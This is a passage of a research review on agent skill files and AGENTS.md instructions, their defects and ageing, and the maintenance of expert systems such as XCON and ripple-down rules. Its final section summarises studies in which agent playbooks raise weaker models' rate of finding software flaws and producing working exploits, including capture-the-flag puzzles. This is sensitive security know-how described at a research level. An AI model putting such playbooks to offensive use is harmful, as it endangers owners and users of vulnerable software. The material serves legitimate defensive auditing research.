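Claude's pass rate fell the most overall. It dropped by 4.2 points when Claude could decide which files to load, and by another 7.7, to 43.5%, when the researchers added irrelevant files to make five in all. Claude loaded every curated file in 49% of runs when only those were present and in 31% when they were mixed with others. Qwen's pass rate fell by nearly 10 points when it had to choose, but adding irrelevant files then made no clear difference. Kimi's pass rate did not fall when it chose for itself. It opened at least one file in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude, but telling it to load every file did not help, so its difficulty lay in using the files.

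Liu and colleagues compared ways of searching the library. A keyword search, in which the agent could try several queries, put only 27% of the curated files among the top five results. Searching by meaning works better. A program converts each description into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and then looks for the closest match. A single search of this kind, using the task description as the query, found 47%. When the agent could rephrase its query, inspect the results and try again, the figure rose to 63%. The best method, which also let the agent use keywords and search the full text of the files, found 65.5%. Having to search lowered Claude's score by 3.4 points beyond what it had already lost by choosing among five files, and Qwen's by 7.0.

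The loss from adapting appears when the library no longer contains the curated files and the agent has to adapt general ones. Claude lost only 1.7 points at this stage, Qwen 7.0 and Kimi 13.7. The size of these losses depends on the order in which the researchers introduced the difficulties. Claude was opening a file in fewer than half of its runs even when the curated files were available, so it had little left to lose when they disappeared, while Kimi was still benefiting a lot from them.

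Liu and colleagues also tried to recover the loss by having the agent rewrite the files it found. The agent first attempted the task, judged its own result without seeing the answer, and combined the useful parts of several files into a new one. When the library included the curated files, this raised Claude from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen from 26.7% to 30.8%, but lowered Kimi from 33.5% to 26.7%. When the curated files were missing, Claude did not improve, and the other two gained at most 3.3 points. Rewriting seems to concentrate relevant knowledge already in the files, but it cannot add much that they lack. Some of the improvement may come from the practice attempt.

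The results were better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed for use with skill files. Files from the same library raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's stayed at about 44%. With rewritten files, all three models scored 4 to 10 points higher than they did unaided. A large public library can therefore help somewhat with common kinds of work, because it is more likely to contain something relevant. SkillsBench tasks are more specialised, and a general file is a poor substitute for a specialised one.

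### Defects in public files

Many public files make it needlessly hard for an agent to choose the right one. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* applied 31 automatic checks to 138,133 files and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. About 67% had a fault in the information that an agent uses to select a file. The most common such fault was a description with no guidance on when to use the skill, which affected 52.3%.

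According to the study, this does not mean that nine files in ten are broken. The checks look for patterns in the text, and nobody ran the files on tasks. The second most common defect, in 44.3% of files, was repeating the skill's name as a heading, which only wastes a few tokens.

The study tested whether poor descriptions make files harder to find. In a keyword search over 20,000 descriptions, a file with sound selection information came first 88.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a file with defects. When queries used only a file's name and location, the figures were 26.7% and 24.3%. These gaps are modest, and a language model choosing from a list might be more or less sensitive to a bad description than a keyword search. Users do report such problems, though, including skills that never activate even when their descriptions match the request.

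Other defects tie a file to its author's setup, such as folder names from the author's own computer, commands that work on only one operating system, or the name of a particular model. The researchers suggest, without direct evidence, that many people solve a problem in conversation with an AI and then save the conversation as a skill. This hypothesis would explain why so many files contain details from a single occasion. The researchers also read by hand 419 files without defects, all from popular repositories. These files recorded the conventions of a particular project or service and left out the general programming advice that a model could produce unaided.

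### Instruction files for software projects

Software developers use a related kind of file, AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically, so the agent does not have to find or choose it. The file sits in a project's main folder and contains instructions for any agent that works on the project, typically an overview of the code, the commands for running tests, and style rules. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

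Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents, with models ranging from GPT-5.2 to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 300 established tasks from popular projects and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own files. An agent succeeded if its code changes passed a set of tests.

Files that the agents generated with the commands their makers recommend lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones. Files that developers wrote raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds made agents take more steps, and the generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%.

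The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package-management tool uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code when a file was present. Overviews of the project did not help them reach the relevant code faster, presumably because a capable agent can navigate a folder without one. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that the agent could not learn from the project.

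In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects and likewise found that context files had no measurable effect on success. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, since it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. When an agent narrowly failed, it usually had the facts it needed but made a mistake in the design or the code, which a file of facts about the project could not have prevented.

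One fact did seem to help. The file for a project called opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and its average working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. Codex did not speed up, and the result is based on five tasks, so it is only suggestive.

Both studies measure success by tests, which do not check whether new code follows a project's conventions. A developer who writes an AGENTS.md file mainly to get agents to follow those conventions may be getting what they want. But an agent that already has a good approach to a problem gains little from a description of one. The test results fit this, and so does the finding by Li and colleagues that skill files helped less in software engineering than in most other fields.

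### Are weaker agents more exposed?

Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant files and that weaker models are more likely to perform worse because of them. If so, the agents that a good file could help most are also the most vulnerable to a poor one. The finding is plausible because recognizing that a file does not apply takes some of the same understanding as doing the task without it.

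The clearest support is that when the library held nothing written for the task, Claude opened a file in 16% of runs, Kimi in 38% and Qwen in 55%. But the models ran in different harnesses, which also affect how often an agent opens files.

The pass rates are weaker evidence. Kimi scored 2.0 points below its unaided score, and Qwen 0.8 points. With 252 runs in each setting, these differences amount to about five runs for Kimi and two for Qwen, which could easily be chance. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi gained slightly more from the library than Claude did.

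Strong models have also had some of the largest losses. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, one untested file lowered GPT-5.4's score on office documents by nearly 30 points, while the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, gained the most on average.

A file that does not fit can hurt a strong agent more, because an agent that passes 50% of its runs unaided can lose 50 points, while one that passes 20% can lose at most 20. A strong agent may also carry out a bad instruction more thoroughly, as Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to have done with the small model's spreadsheet file. The evidence suggests that weaker agents are more likely to use a file that does not fit, but it does not show that they lose more when they do. Someone who relies on a weaker agent still has good reason to be careful about which files they install, because the agent is less likely to reject a bad one.

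### Stated limits and a simple fallback

Li and colleagues trace all three kinds of harm in their audit to files that present one procedure as the correct one without describing where it applies or what to do if it fails. They propose that the header of every skill file list the expected token and tool use, the procedure's limits, and a simpler fallback method. The header for the cruise-control task could mark the elaborate optimisation as optional and give a basic controller as the fallback.

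Cyc's builders did something similar when they attached assumptions to each statement, but this should take much less work. They had to write every assumption in a formal language, whereas a language model can read "for American river gauges only" and work out that the file will not help with a river in France.

Nobody seems to have tested the proposal on the tasks where files did harm. Some indirect evidence supports it, since agents generally follow specific instructions in a file, and the one-line warning about opshin's slow tests apparently changed what Claude Code did. The limits would work best in the description, because a limit further down could stop an agent from following the wrong file's instructions but not from opening the file.

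An author can state only the limits they have noticed, and the builders of the first TEA lasers had not noticed that the lead had to be short. A fallback helps because it gives the agent another way to proceed even if the author did not foresee the cause of the failure. The surest way to check for limits that nobody has noticed is to run the agent on a few real tasks with and without the file.

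## Keeping written knowledge correct

A file that passes such a test can be wrong a year later, because the things it describes change. One of the best records of the work needed to keep a large body of written expertise correct comes from XCON, an expert system that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

### XCON

DEC's customers could choose from a wide range of parts when ordering a VAX computer. Some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders and wrote instructions for assembling each machine. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a DEC employee, recalls that this work had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed.

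John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, then built a program of IF-THEN rules for the task. He called it R1, and DEC renamed it XCON. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program took a purchase order, added or substituted parts until the order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's factories used it regularly from January 1980.

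Before that, six experts examined the program's output for 50 orders and spent one to two hours on each. They found errors, and the developers changed the rules and ran the same orders again. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a history that draws on McDermott's papers, adds that the experts rarely thought of exceptional cases when asked but recognised them when they saw a faulty diagram. The geologist who knew Shap granite on sight had the same kind of knowledge.

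XCON was a commercial success. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* reports DEC's own figure of about $40 million a year in avoided mistakes, and notes that the system cost many millions to develop.

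XCON also kept growing. KubeDojo, citing a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and McDermott, reports about 250 rules in April 1979, 850 at the end of 1980, 2,000 in 1982 and 3,300 in November 1983, when the system also held descriptions of 5,500 components. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts the total at 6,200, and the University of Auckland gives 10,129 for September 1988. The last increase is so large that these two sources may have counted rules differently.

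The work was greater than the growth in rules suggests, because existing rules changed too. Soloway and colleagues estimate that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day.

DEC had to learn how to maintain XCON. The version Carnegie Mellon delivered in 1980 could configure many orders, but DEC could not yet depend on it. Most of the engineers who took it over were not AI specialists, and none knew OPS-4, the language its rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain the system themselves. When DEC acquired a related system for its sales staff, it had to train more people, because XCON's maintainers had no time to spare. It later set up a training programme of 14 weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system.

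### Why the rules were hard to change

The University of Auckland prints one XCON rule in English and cites Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), a retrospective by members of DEC's team. The rule places one type of disk drive in a cabinet. It has 14 conditions and five actions, including these:

> IF the current step is mounting parts in containers,
> and the computer is not one of five named VAX models,
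> and every drive on the "idc" bus already has a place,
> and the unibus cabinets have no space left for disks,
> and the top space of a disk cabinet is free,
> THEN put the drive there and record its connection to its controller.

A bus is a set of shared wires that connects devices to the processor. The conditions about the idc bus and the unibus cabinets delay the rule until other rules have placed other drives, and are unrelated to whether this drive fits in this cabinet. Changing how those other drives are placed could break this rule even if the rule itself is not edited.

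The list of excluded models could also cause errors. If DEC launched a new VAX that the rule should not cover, the rule would still apply to it until somebody added the model to the list. A maintainer would have to know that the list existed, and similar lists could be anywhere among thousands of rules.

Clancey had found the same problem in MYCIN, where the order of a rule's conditions concealed a diagnostic strategy. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) identifies it as a major difficulty with large rule bases in general. Because nobody has written down what each rule is for, the next maintainer struggles to understand the rules or change them safely.

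DEC responded with RIME, a new rule language, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Bachant (1988), in *RIME*, describes it as a programming method that helps people design and develop an expert system, and as groundwork for a tool that might one day acquire the knowledge automatically. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, credit Bachant's work with a scheme for dividing the rules into modules. The modules let each maintainer specialise in part of DEC's product knowledge, which was too complex for one person to maintain.

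In Yen and colleagues' design, one rule displays a car's status when the driver's door opens, and separate procedures check the tyre pressure and the brake fluid. Because the rule's purpose is kept separate from its details, a maintainer can add a check for a low battery without reading or changing the rule about the door.

It is hard to say how much effort RIME saved, because Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential while DEC was still writing the new system and did not study several years of maintenance. No reorganisation could have reduced the number of new products. Wright and colleagues, who built a similar system for telephone equipment at AT&T, saw some products change almost as fast as DEC's. They found the timing harder than the volume, because the program had to change on the same day as the product.

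AT&T's official product information was in engineering drawings that many employees could not read. Staff had rewritten parts of it as paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which often went out of date when the drawings changed. A new system, PROSE, replaced these copies with a single knowledge base for sales staff, engineers and customer service. Its formal language also let the program detect many contradictions automatically, though this check would not catch knowledge that was consistent but out of date.

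### Ripple-down rules

GARVAN-ES1, an Australian expert system that interpreted thyroid blood tests, became hard to maintain even though its subject changed far less than DEC's catalogue did. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year, using about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses.

Compton and Jansen blame the way experts fit each justification to the case in front of them. When a maintainer turns such a justification into a general rule, the rule can make previously correct answers wrong, and the maintainer has to deal with these side effects in the next correction.

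Their method, ripple-down rules, keeps each justification in the context in which the expert gave it. It works as follows:

1. The program tests a case against the first rule. If the rule applies, the program goes on to that rule's exceptions. If it does not, the program tries the next alternative at the same level.
2. The last rule that applied supplies the conclusion.
3. If an expert disagrees, they enter the right conclusion. The program compares the new case with the one stored when somebody wrote the faulty rule, and lists the differences.
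4. The expert chooses one or more of the differences as the condition of a new rule.
5. The program attaches the new rule as an exception to the rule that fired, after any exceptions already there, and stores the new case with it as a test.

If no rule applied at all, the new rule becomes another alternative at the top level.

A simplified example with three rules and two corrections shows the effect. TSH is a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and T4 (thyroxine) is the main hormone the thyroid produces. A high TSH level usually means the thyroid is making too little T4.

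| Case | TSH | T4 | Takes thyroxine tablets | Program's conclusion | Expert's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | No | None | Underactive thyroid |
| B | High | Normal | Yes | Underactive thyroid | Dose may be too low |
| C | High | High | Yes | Dose may be too low | Tablets taken irregularly |

Case A leads the expert to write rule 1, which infers an underactive thyroid from high TSH. Rule 1 gives the wrong comment on case B. The program lists two differences from case A, the normal T4 and the tablets, and the expert chooses the tablets, which gives rule 2. Case C then gets the wrong comment from rule 2. It differs from case B only in its high T4, so that becomes the condition of rule 3. The result is:

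- Rule 1: IF TSH is high, THEN the thyroid is underactive. (Test: case A)
  - Exception, rule 2: IF the patient takes thyroxine tablets, THEN the dose may be too low. (Test: case B)
    - Exception, rule 3: IF T4 is high, THEN the patient may be taking the tablets irregularly. (Test: case C)

Rule 3 would be absurd on its own, since a high T4 level more often points to an overactive thyroid. But the system never checks rule 3 for a patient with high T4, low TSH and no tablets, because rule 1 does not apply to them. The expert needed to name only one condition for rule 3 because its position among the rules determined the others.

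The new rule also cannot change the answer for the stored case, because that case does not meet the rule's condition. This guarantee covers only stored cases, so an expert who chooses too broad a condition can still make the system get other cases wrong that it used to get right. The method can also require someone to enter the same knowledge several times, for example when irregular tablet-taking matters under more than one top-level rule.

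When the developers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form, it needed about 550 simpler rules, and they could add ten rules an hour instead of two a day. Part of that increase probably came from rebuilding a system whose contents people already knew. Even so, a maintainer who has to examine one stored case instead of 650 rules should work much faster.

The method is still used in commercial pathology software. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2020) is the manual for a product that adds interpretive comments to patients' reports, using rules that a laboratory's own experts write and maintain. The first time the rules produce a new kind of report, an expert must review it, correct it if necessary and approve it before it reaches a clinician. After that, the expert can let the software release such reports automatically. The manual is evidence that laboratories still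 have a use for the method, but it does not show how accurate the comments are.

That review step also partly answers McCarthy's complaint that expert systems do not recognise their own limits. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, a paper from the same line of research, aims to go further with a system that detects when a case is beyond its competence and requests help. This would be an occasional warning to check the output in a mature system, and a request for another rule in a new one.

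### Why most early expert systems fell out of use

XCON and GARVAN-ES1 lasted because people kept maintaining them. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) examined what happened to commercial systems more generally, using a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the systems in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or their owners had abandoned them, while about a third were still thriving.

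Many systems were short-lived for mostly managerial reasons. Gill found that they did not last because users did not accept them, developers left, passing them from developers to maintainers was difficult, and the organisation's priorities changed, rather than because they failed to meet technical or economic goals.

The two kinds of explanation partly overlap. A rule base that only its author can understand will be abandoned when the author leaves, and DEC's year of training shows how long a handover could take. But Gill's result suggests that better rule languages would have saved only some of the abandoned systems. If users ignore a program or its department has lost interest, nobody will update it, however easy that is.

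### How a skill file ages

Skill files in the current format have existed only since October 2025, a much shorter period than XCON's history or the five years that Gill covered, so there are no long-run data yet on how they age. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* deliberately included files from neglected projects, but it examined all its files at a single point in time and so cannot show how quickly good files go bad. Still, the expert systems and the way skill files work suggest three kinds of ageing, each of which needs a different remedy.

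**Correct guides can become wrong when the world changes.** The flood guides from SkillsBench depend on the address of a table, the layout of its columns and a particular software package, all of which other people control. If the address stops working, the agent gets an error and can look for the new one. But if the Weather Service kept the same columns and redefined one of the warning levels, the agent would return a plausible but wrong number of flood days, and nobody would notice.

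AT&T's experience suggests writing down as few changeable facts as possible. The flood guide points to the official table of thresholds instead of copying it, so the thresholds stay current without edits to the guide. Copying whole skill files causes the same problem as AT&T's spreadsheets, because a correction to the original does not automatically reach the copies.

Automatic checkers can catch some warning signs in skill files. The official validator checks the syntax of the header, and an independent tool called agnix applies 385 rules across six agent platforms. The 31 checks in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* include some that look for signs of unfinished work and for commands that run on only one operating system. But these tools examine how a file is written, so they don't help find a well-formed instruction that is no longer true.

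The departure of the author or owner was one of the main causes of disuse in Gill's survey. In the collection of public skill files behind *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, 47% of the code repositories contained just one skill file, while one held 17,284. Neither figure proves neglect, since the owner of one file may maintain it well. But spending ten minutes on each of the 17,284 files would take about 2,900 hours, so a person probably doesn't review them all regularly.

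Someone who takes over a skill file has an easier start than DEC's engineers did, because the file is mostly ordinary English. But they may understand an instruction without knowing why it is there. A rule never to use a certain data source may exist because the source was unreliable for a week in 2025, or because using it would breach a contract. A successor who doesn't know which will probably leave the rule alone, so after a few years the file will be full of rules that nobody dares to delete.

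Ripple-down rules suggest keeping the task that prompted each instruction. The successor can then run the task without the instruction and see what happens. This works for the unreliable data source but not for the contract, because there the run would succeed and the harm would appear later. In such cases the author has to write down the reason for the instruction.

The history of edits also helps, and programmers already have good tools for recording it, but it should stay outside SKILL.md. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* counts a list of past changes inside the file as a defect, because the agent has to read it every time without benefit.

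A newer language model may already handle what a file explains. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without files outscored its predecessor with them. The file then costs money to read and may make the model perform worse. Expert systems did not have this problem. XCON's rules became wrong when products changed, but they never became unnecessary, because its inference engine never learned enough about disk drives to work without them.

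Some parts of a file go out of date faster than others. General advice on method is the part a better model is most likely to make redundant. Local facts, such as the warning about opshin's slow tests, stay useful to any model until the project changes. Workarounds for a particular model's weaknesses probably go out of date soonest, and they can severely hurt the performance of a stronger model, as the spreadsheet file did with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

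Recording which model a workaround was written for would help. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* treats fixed model names as a portability defect, which is sensible if the file tells the agent to call that model. A note that a workaround applies to only one model helps portability, but a checker that matches text patterns may not distinguish such a note from an instruction to call the model.

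### Testing an edit

A skill file has no equivalent of the ripple-down guarantee. The program that runs ripple-down rules cannot reach rule 3 unless rules 1 and 2 apply. A language model reads all of SKILL.md, so an exception meant for one kind of task can affect its behaviour on another. The only way to find out whether this has happened is to rerun old tasks after every edit, which programmers call regression testing.

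Belikova and colleagues built a system to correct skill files. It numbers each file's versions and links the log of every run to the version the agent used. A model reads the logs, identifies what went wrong and proposes a revised file. The system then tests the revision and either adopts it or goes back to the earlier version. A single revision of a set of hand-written files by OpenAI's Codex raised the average success rate by 3.7 to 6.7 points, depending on the size of the model that used them.

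These revisions could also go wrong in ways that XCON's maintainers would have recognised. Belikova and colleagues gave five automatic revision systems logs to learn from and measured the average share of checks that an agent passed on documents, spreadsheets and slides. With a narrow range of experience, EvoSkill raised the agent's score by 14.9 points on the tasks it had learned from but lowered it by 2.7 on new ones. Another system, Hermes, raised the score on new tasks by 18.0 points with more varied experience but lowered it by 1.4 with narrow experience. EvoSkill, however, did slightly worse on new tasks with varied experience than with narrow experience.

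An edit can also help one group of users and hurt another. When the system revised a file for handling PDFs using project managers' tasks, their scores rose by 11.7 points. A revision based on data scientists' tasks raised their scores by 6.2 points. When the two groups swapped files, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly want summaries from a PDF, while data scientists want to extract data. A company could keep a version for each group, but it would have to maintain both. If it keeps only one, its tests need to include tasks from both groups, or a maintainer will see the improvement for one group and miss the decline for the other.

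### Which costs have fallen

Skill files reduce maintenance work most clearly by making edits easier. DEC's maintainers needed months of training to write rules, but anyone who knows the work can correct a sentence in a skill file, and a model can draft the correction. A company may no longer need a specialist group just to keep the files readable and well organised.

Testing has also become cheaper where a program can check the result. Checking XCON's 50 orders took at least 50 hours of experts' time. An agent could attempt 50 tasks three times with the old file and three times with the new one for $27, at the nine cents per task that Vals AI measured for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

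Those runs would reveal a severe decline but not a small one, because a language model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If an agent passes about half its runs, testing each version 150 times gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the difference between them. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 runs of each version, assuming the runs are independent. Running both versions that many times would cost about $140 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about $7,000 with Claude Fable 5.1, for which Vals AI reports a cost of $4.52 per task. XCON did not have this problem because the same rules always gave the same configuration for the same order.

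Like the file, the tests go out of date. If a laboratory changes how it measures TSH, the level that counts as high may change too, and some of the stored cases will then have the wrong answers. A regression test would reject a correct edit that disagrees with one of those cases. Improvement loops such as SkillOpt would have the same problem, since they accept an edit only when the score rises. Someone has to notice that the measurement has changed and decide what the new answers should be.

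This is the part of upkeep where the effort required has fallen least. A model can search for a new version of a public interface, but it may have no way to discover that a hospital changed its policy at a meeting. It also cannot settle a disagreement between two departments over what a good report looks like. An organisation therefore still needs to name a person for each important file, give them the authority to change it, and make sure they hear about changes in time. Gill's survey suggests that the survival of expert systems depended more on this kind of arrangement than on the quality of their rules.

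## Do playbooks make weaker agents better at finding and exploiting software flaws

Computer security is a good field for playbooks that improve through testing, because a program can often check within minutes whether a flaw is real. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is a working demonstration of that misuse. Defenders and attackers both look for flaws, so both can use a playbook for finding them.

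Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, tested whether a stronger agent can write an audit playbook that helps weaker ones. Their system, EvoHunt, learns from public advisories, which are records of known flaws in released software. They chose serious flaws that an agent can reproduce on an isolated computer. They used 813 published from 2023 to 2025 to develop the playbook and 371 published from January to April 2026 to test it. The agent receives the flawed program's source code but not the advisory, and it may not search for information about the flaw.

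### How EvoHunt writes a playbook

The playbook starts empty and develops in rounds:

1. An audit agent examines about a dozen programs, once with the best playbook so far and once with a proposed revision.
2. An evaluator, which has the advisories, scores how well each run identified the known flaw and demonstrated it.
3. The playbook with the higher score becomes the new best version.
4. A reviser reads the record of failures and writes the next revision, which faces its first test on the next batch.

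Wang and colleagues ran this process twice, once with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Codex and once with GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the open-source harness OpenCode. Each run accepted 38 changes. The researchers then froze the final playbooks, which had 1,616 and 2,177 lines. Agents rarely find the known flaw, so a comparison on a dozen programs is noisy, and each run probably accepted some changes by luck.

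In the final test, a report counted as a match only if it identified the same faulty component and the same cause as the advisory. GPT-5.4 judged every report and sorted the matches by their evidence. Some demonstrated the harm, others triggered the faulty code without showing harm, and the rest only described the flaw.

Both models improved with their own playbooks. GPT-5.4 went from 6 matches and 4 demonstrated exploits to 23 of each. GLM-5.1 went from 36 matches to 42 and from 18 exploits to 31. For comparison, OpenAI's commercial auditing product, Codex Security, had 34 matches and 13 exploits on the same programs.

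### What the weaker models gained

Wang and colleagues gave the frozen playbooks to two open models from Alibaba. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion but uses only 3 billion at a time, so it needs less computation and is weaker on this test. Each model also received a short supplement, which EvoHunt had developed from that model's own training runs to correct its departures from the playbook. The gains therefore come from the playbook and supplement together.

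| Model | Playbook written by | Matches (of 371) | Match rate (%) | Demonstrated exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 9 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.4 | 19 | 5.1 | 17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.1 | 24 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 4 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4 | 7 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-5.1 | 17 | 4.6 | 7 |

With GLM-5.1's playbook, the two models' match rates rose from 2.4% to 6.5% and from 1.1% to 4.6%. Exploit counts rose less. The 27-billion-parameter model roughly doubled its count with either playbook, while the smaller model's count rose from 4 to 7 with one playbook and fell to 3 with the other. Six of the smaller model's 17 matches with GLM-5.1's playbook were descriptions without working evidence.

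The increase in matches is probably real. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the increase is 4.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. That model's best increase in exploits is 2.4 points, with a margin of 2.6, so chance could explain it, although comparing the runs flaw by flaw might give a clearer answer. The smaller model's changes in exploits are well within the margin.

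All these rates are low, and even with the better playbook, the 27-billion-parameter model missed more than nine in ten target flaws. But the scoring ignores any other flaw an agent finds in the same program, so members of the team checked samples of the serious ones to see how many were real. They rejected 26% of the sample from the 27-billion-parameter model with GLM-5.1's playbook. The model reported 194 such findings, so about 140 may have been real, compared with about 13 of the 16 it reported without a playbook. These totals are rough, because the samples contained only 27 and 15 findings and several findings may describe the same flaw. They still suggest that the playbook helped the model find many more real flaws than the match rate shows. The smaller model's reports were much less reliable, and the team rejected about two thirds of the sample.

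The playbook narrowed the gap between strong and weak agents in matches but widened it in exploits. Without playbooks, GLM-5.1 had 27 more matches than the 27-billion-parameter model and 10 more exploits. When both used GLM-5.1's playbook, its lead in matches fell to 18 but its lead in exploits grew to 16. The same thing happened with the smaller model. A weaker agent can apparently use the playbook to look in the right places, but the stronger agent benefits more from it when producing a working exploit.

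GPT-5.4 is an odd choice of stronger agent on these tasks, since it found fewer of the target flaws without a playbook than the 27-billion-parameter model did. Its large improvement with a playbook suggests that it had the ability but was not using it under the default settings. GLM-5.1 is the clearer case of a stronger agent teaching weaker ones.

Developing both playbooks took a month and cost roughly $1,400 in subscriptions. Auditing one program then typically cost about $0.80 with the 27-billion-parameter model and $0.50 with the smaller one, compared with $1.60 with GLM-5.1. The saving largely disappears when the cost is divided by the number of demonstrated exploits. On these figures, each exploit costs about $17 with the 27-billion-parameter model and its better playbook for exploits, $19 with GLM-5.1 and $26 with the smaller model.

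Wang and colleagues had the resources to develop each playbook only once. They treat the two playbooks as proof that the process can work. Another run might produce a better or worse playbook.

### Why an exhaustive playbook suited the smaller model

The smaller model got more than twice as many matches with GLM-5.1's playbook as with GPT-5.4's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much each playbook leaves to the agent's judgement. GPT-5.4's playbook instructs the agent to concentrate on a few promising parts of a program, drop the others and report only what it can demonstrate. GLM-5.1's instructs the agent to work through everything in turn, and repeats more than thirty times that it should cover every item or keep going after a discovery.

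A strong model can decide which parts of a program deserve attention. A weak model that has to choose what to examine and when to stop may skip the part with the flaw or stop too soon. The exhaustive playbook settles both choices in advance. The Dreyfus brothers similarly described beginners as people who need rules they can apply without experience.

The smaller model's reports fit this explanation. Without a playbook, it submitted 538 findings, and the judge accepted 7% of them as serious. With GPT-5.4's playbook, it submitted 415, and the judge accepted 10%. With GLM-5.1's playbook, it submitted 577, and the judge accepted 31%. Submitting fewer findings helped little because the model was poor at choosing which ones to submit.

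Some of the advantage of GLM-5.1's playbook may instead come from a better fit with the harness. The two weaker models ran in OpenCode, where GLM-5.1 had developed its playbook, while GPT-5.4 had developed its own in Codex. Wang and colleagues base their account on reading the agents' logs, and they did not test it by rewriting one playbook in the style of the other. The 27-billion-parameter model also had more matches with GLM-5.1's playbook but demonstrated slightly more exploits with GPT-5.4's.

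A 2,177-line playbook succeeded, while SkillsBench tasks with the longest files gained almost nothing. This may be because an EvoHunt agent starts with only the main document and opens other parts when it needs them. It could also be because GLM-5.1's playbook covers exhaustively what to check, rather than explaining every aspect of a subject.

In roughly 2% to 7% of cases, an agent found the target flaw with an empty playbook but missed it with an evolved one. Wang and colleagues think the playbooks sometimes directed effort away from simple flaws that a less organised search would have come across. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of these misses.

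### Security puzzles where documentation made no clear difference

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, May 2026) reported a much less encouraging result. It reanalysed an earlier experiment on 15 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player must break into a deliberately flawed program to obtain a secret piece of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, attempted each puzzle three times with each of four amounts of documentation, making 180 runs.

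| Documentation | Length (tokens) | Solved (of 45) | Pass rate (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 35 | 77.8 | 20.1 |
| With lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 | 82.2 | 19.1 |
| With a procedure and templates | 17,253 | 38 | 84.4 | 18.5 |
| With all of these and guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 | 86.7 | 17.1 |

The pass rate rises with each addition, but the differences are not statistically significant. If documentation had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 71% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from the fullest documentation runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. That range includes both zero and the average SkillsBench lift of 16.6 points, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a useless file from a typical good one. Reliably detecting a true gain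 of 9 points would require roughly 290 runs in each condition instead of 45.

Chacko and colleagues argue that even if the gain is real, it does not justify 60 times as much documentation. That figure measures the length of the documents, not the cost of the runs, and the runs with the most documentation were also the shortest on average. The puzzle agent was also given the full text at the start, whereas an agent with ordinary skill files would open only the ones it needed.

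Extra material could mislead the agent. On one puzzle, the agent failed all three attempts with only the tool descriptions, succeeded twice with the procedure and templates, and succeeded once with everything, including lessons from earlier attempts. Those lessons had pushed it towards a method that did not suit the puzzle. Three attempts per condition are too few to measure how common or how large this effect is.

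### Whether feedback can replace written advice

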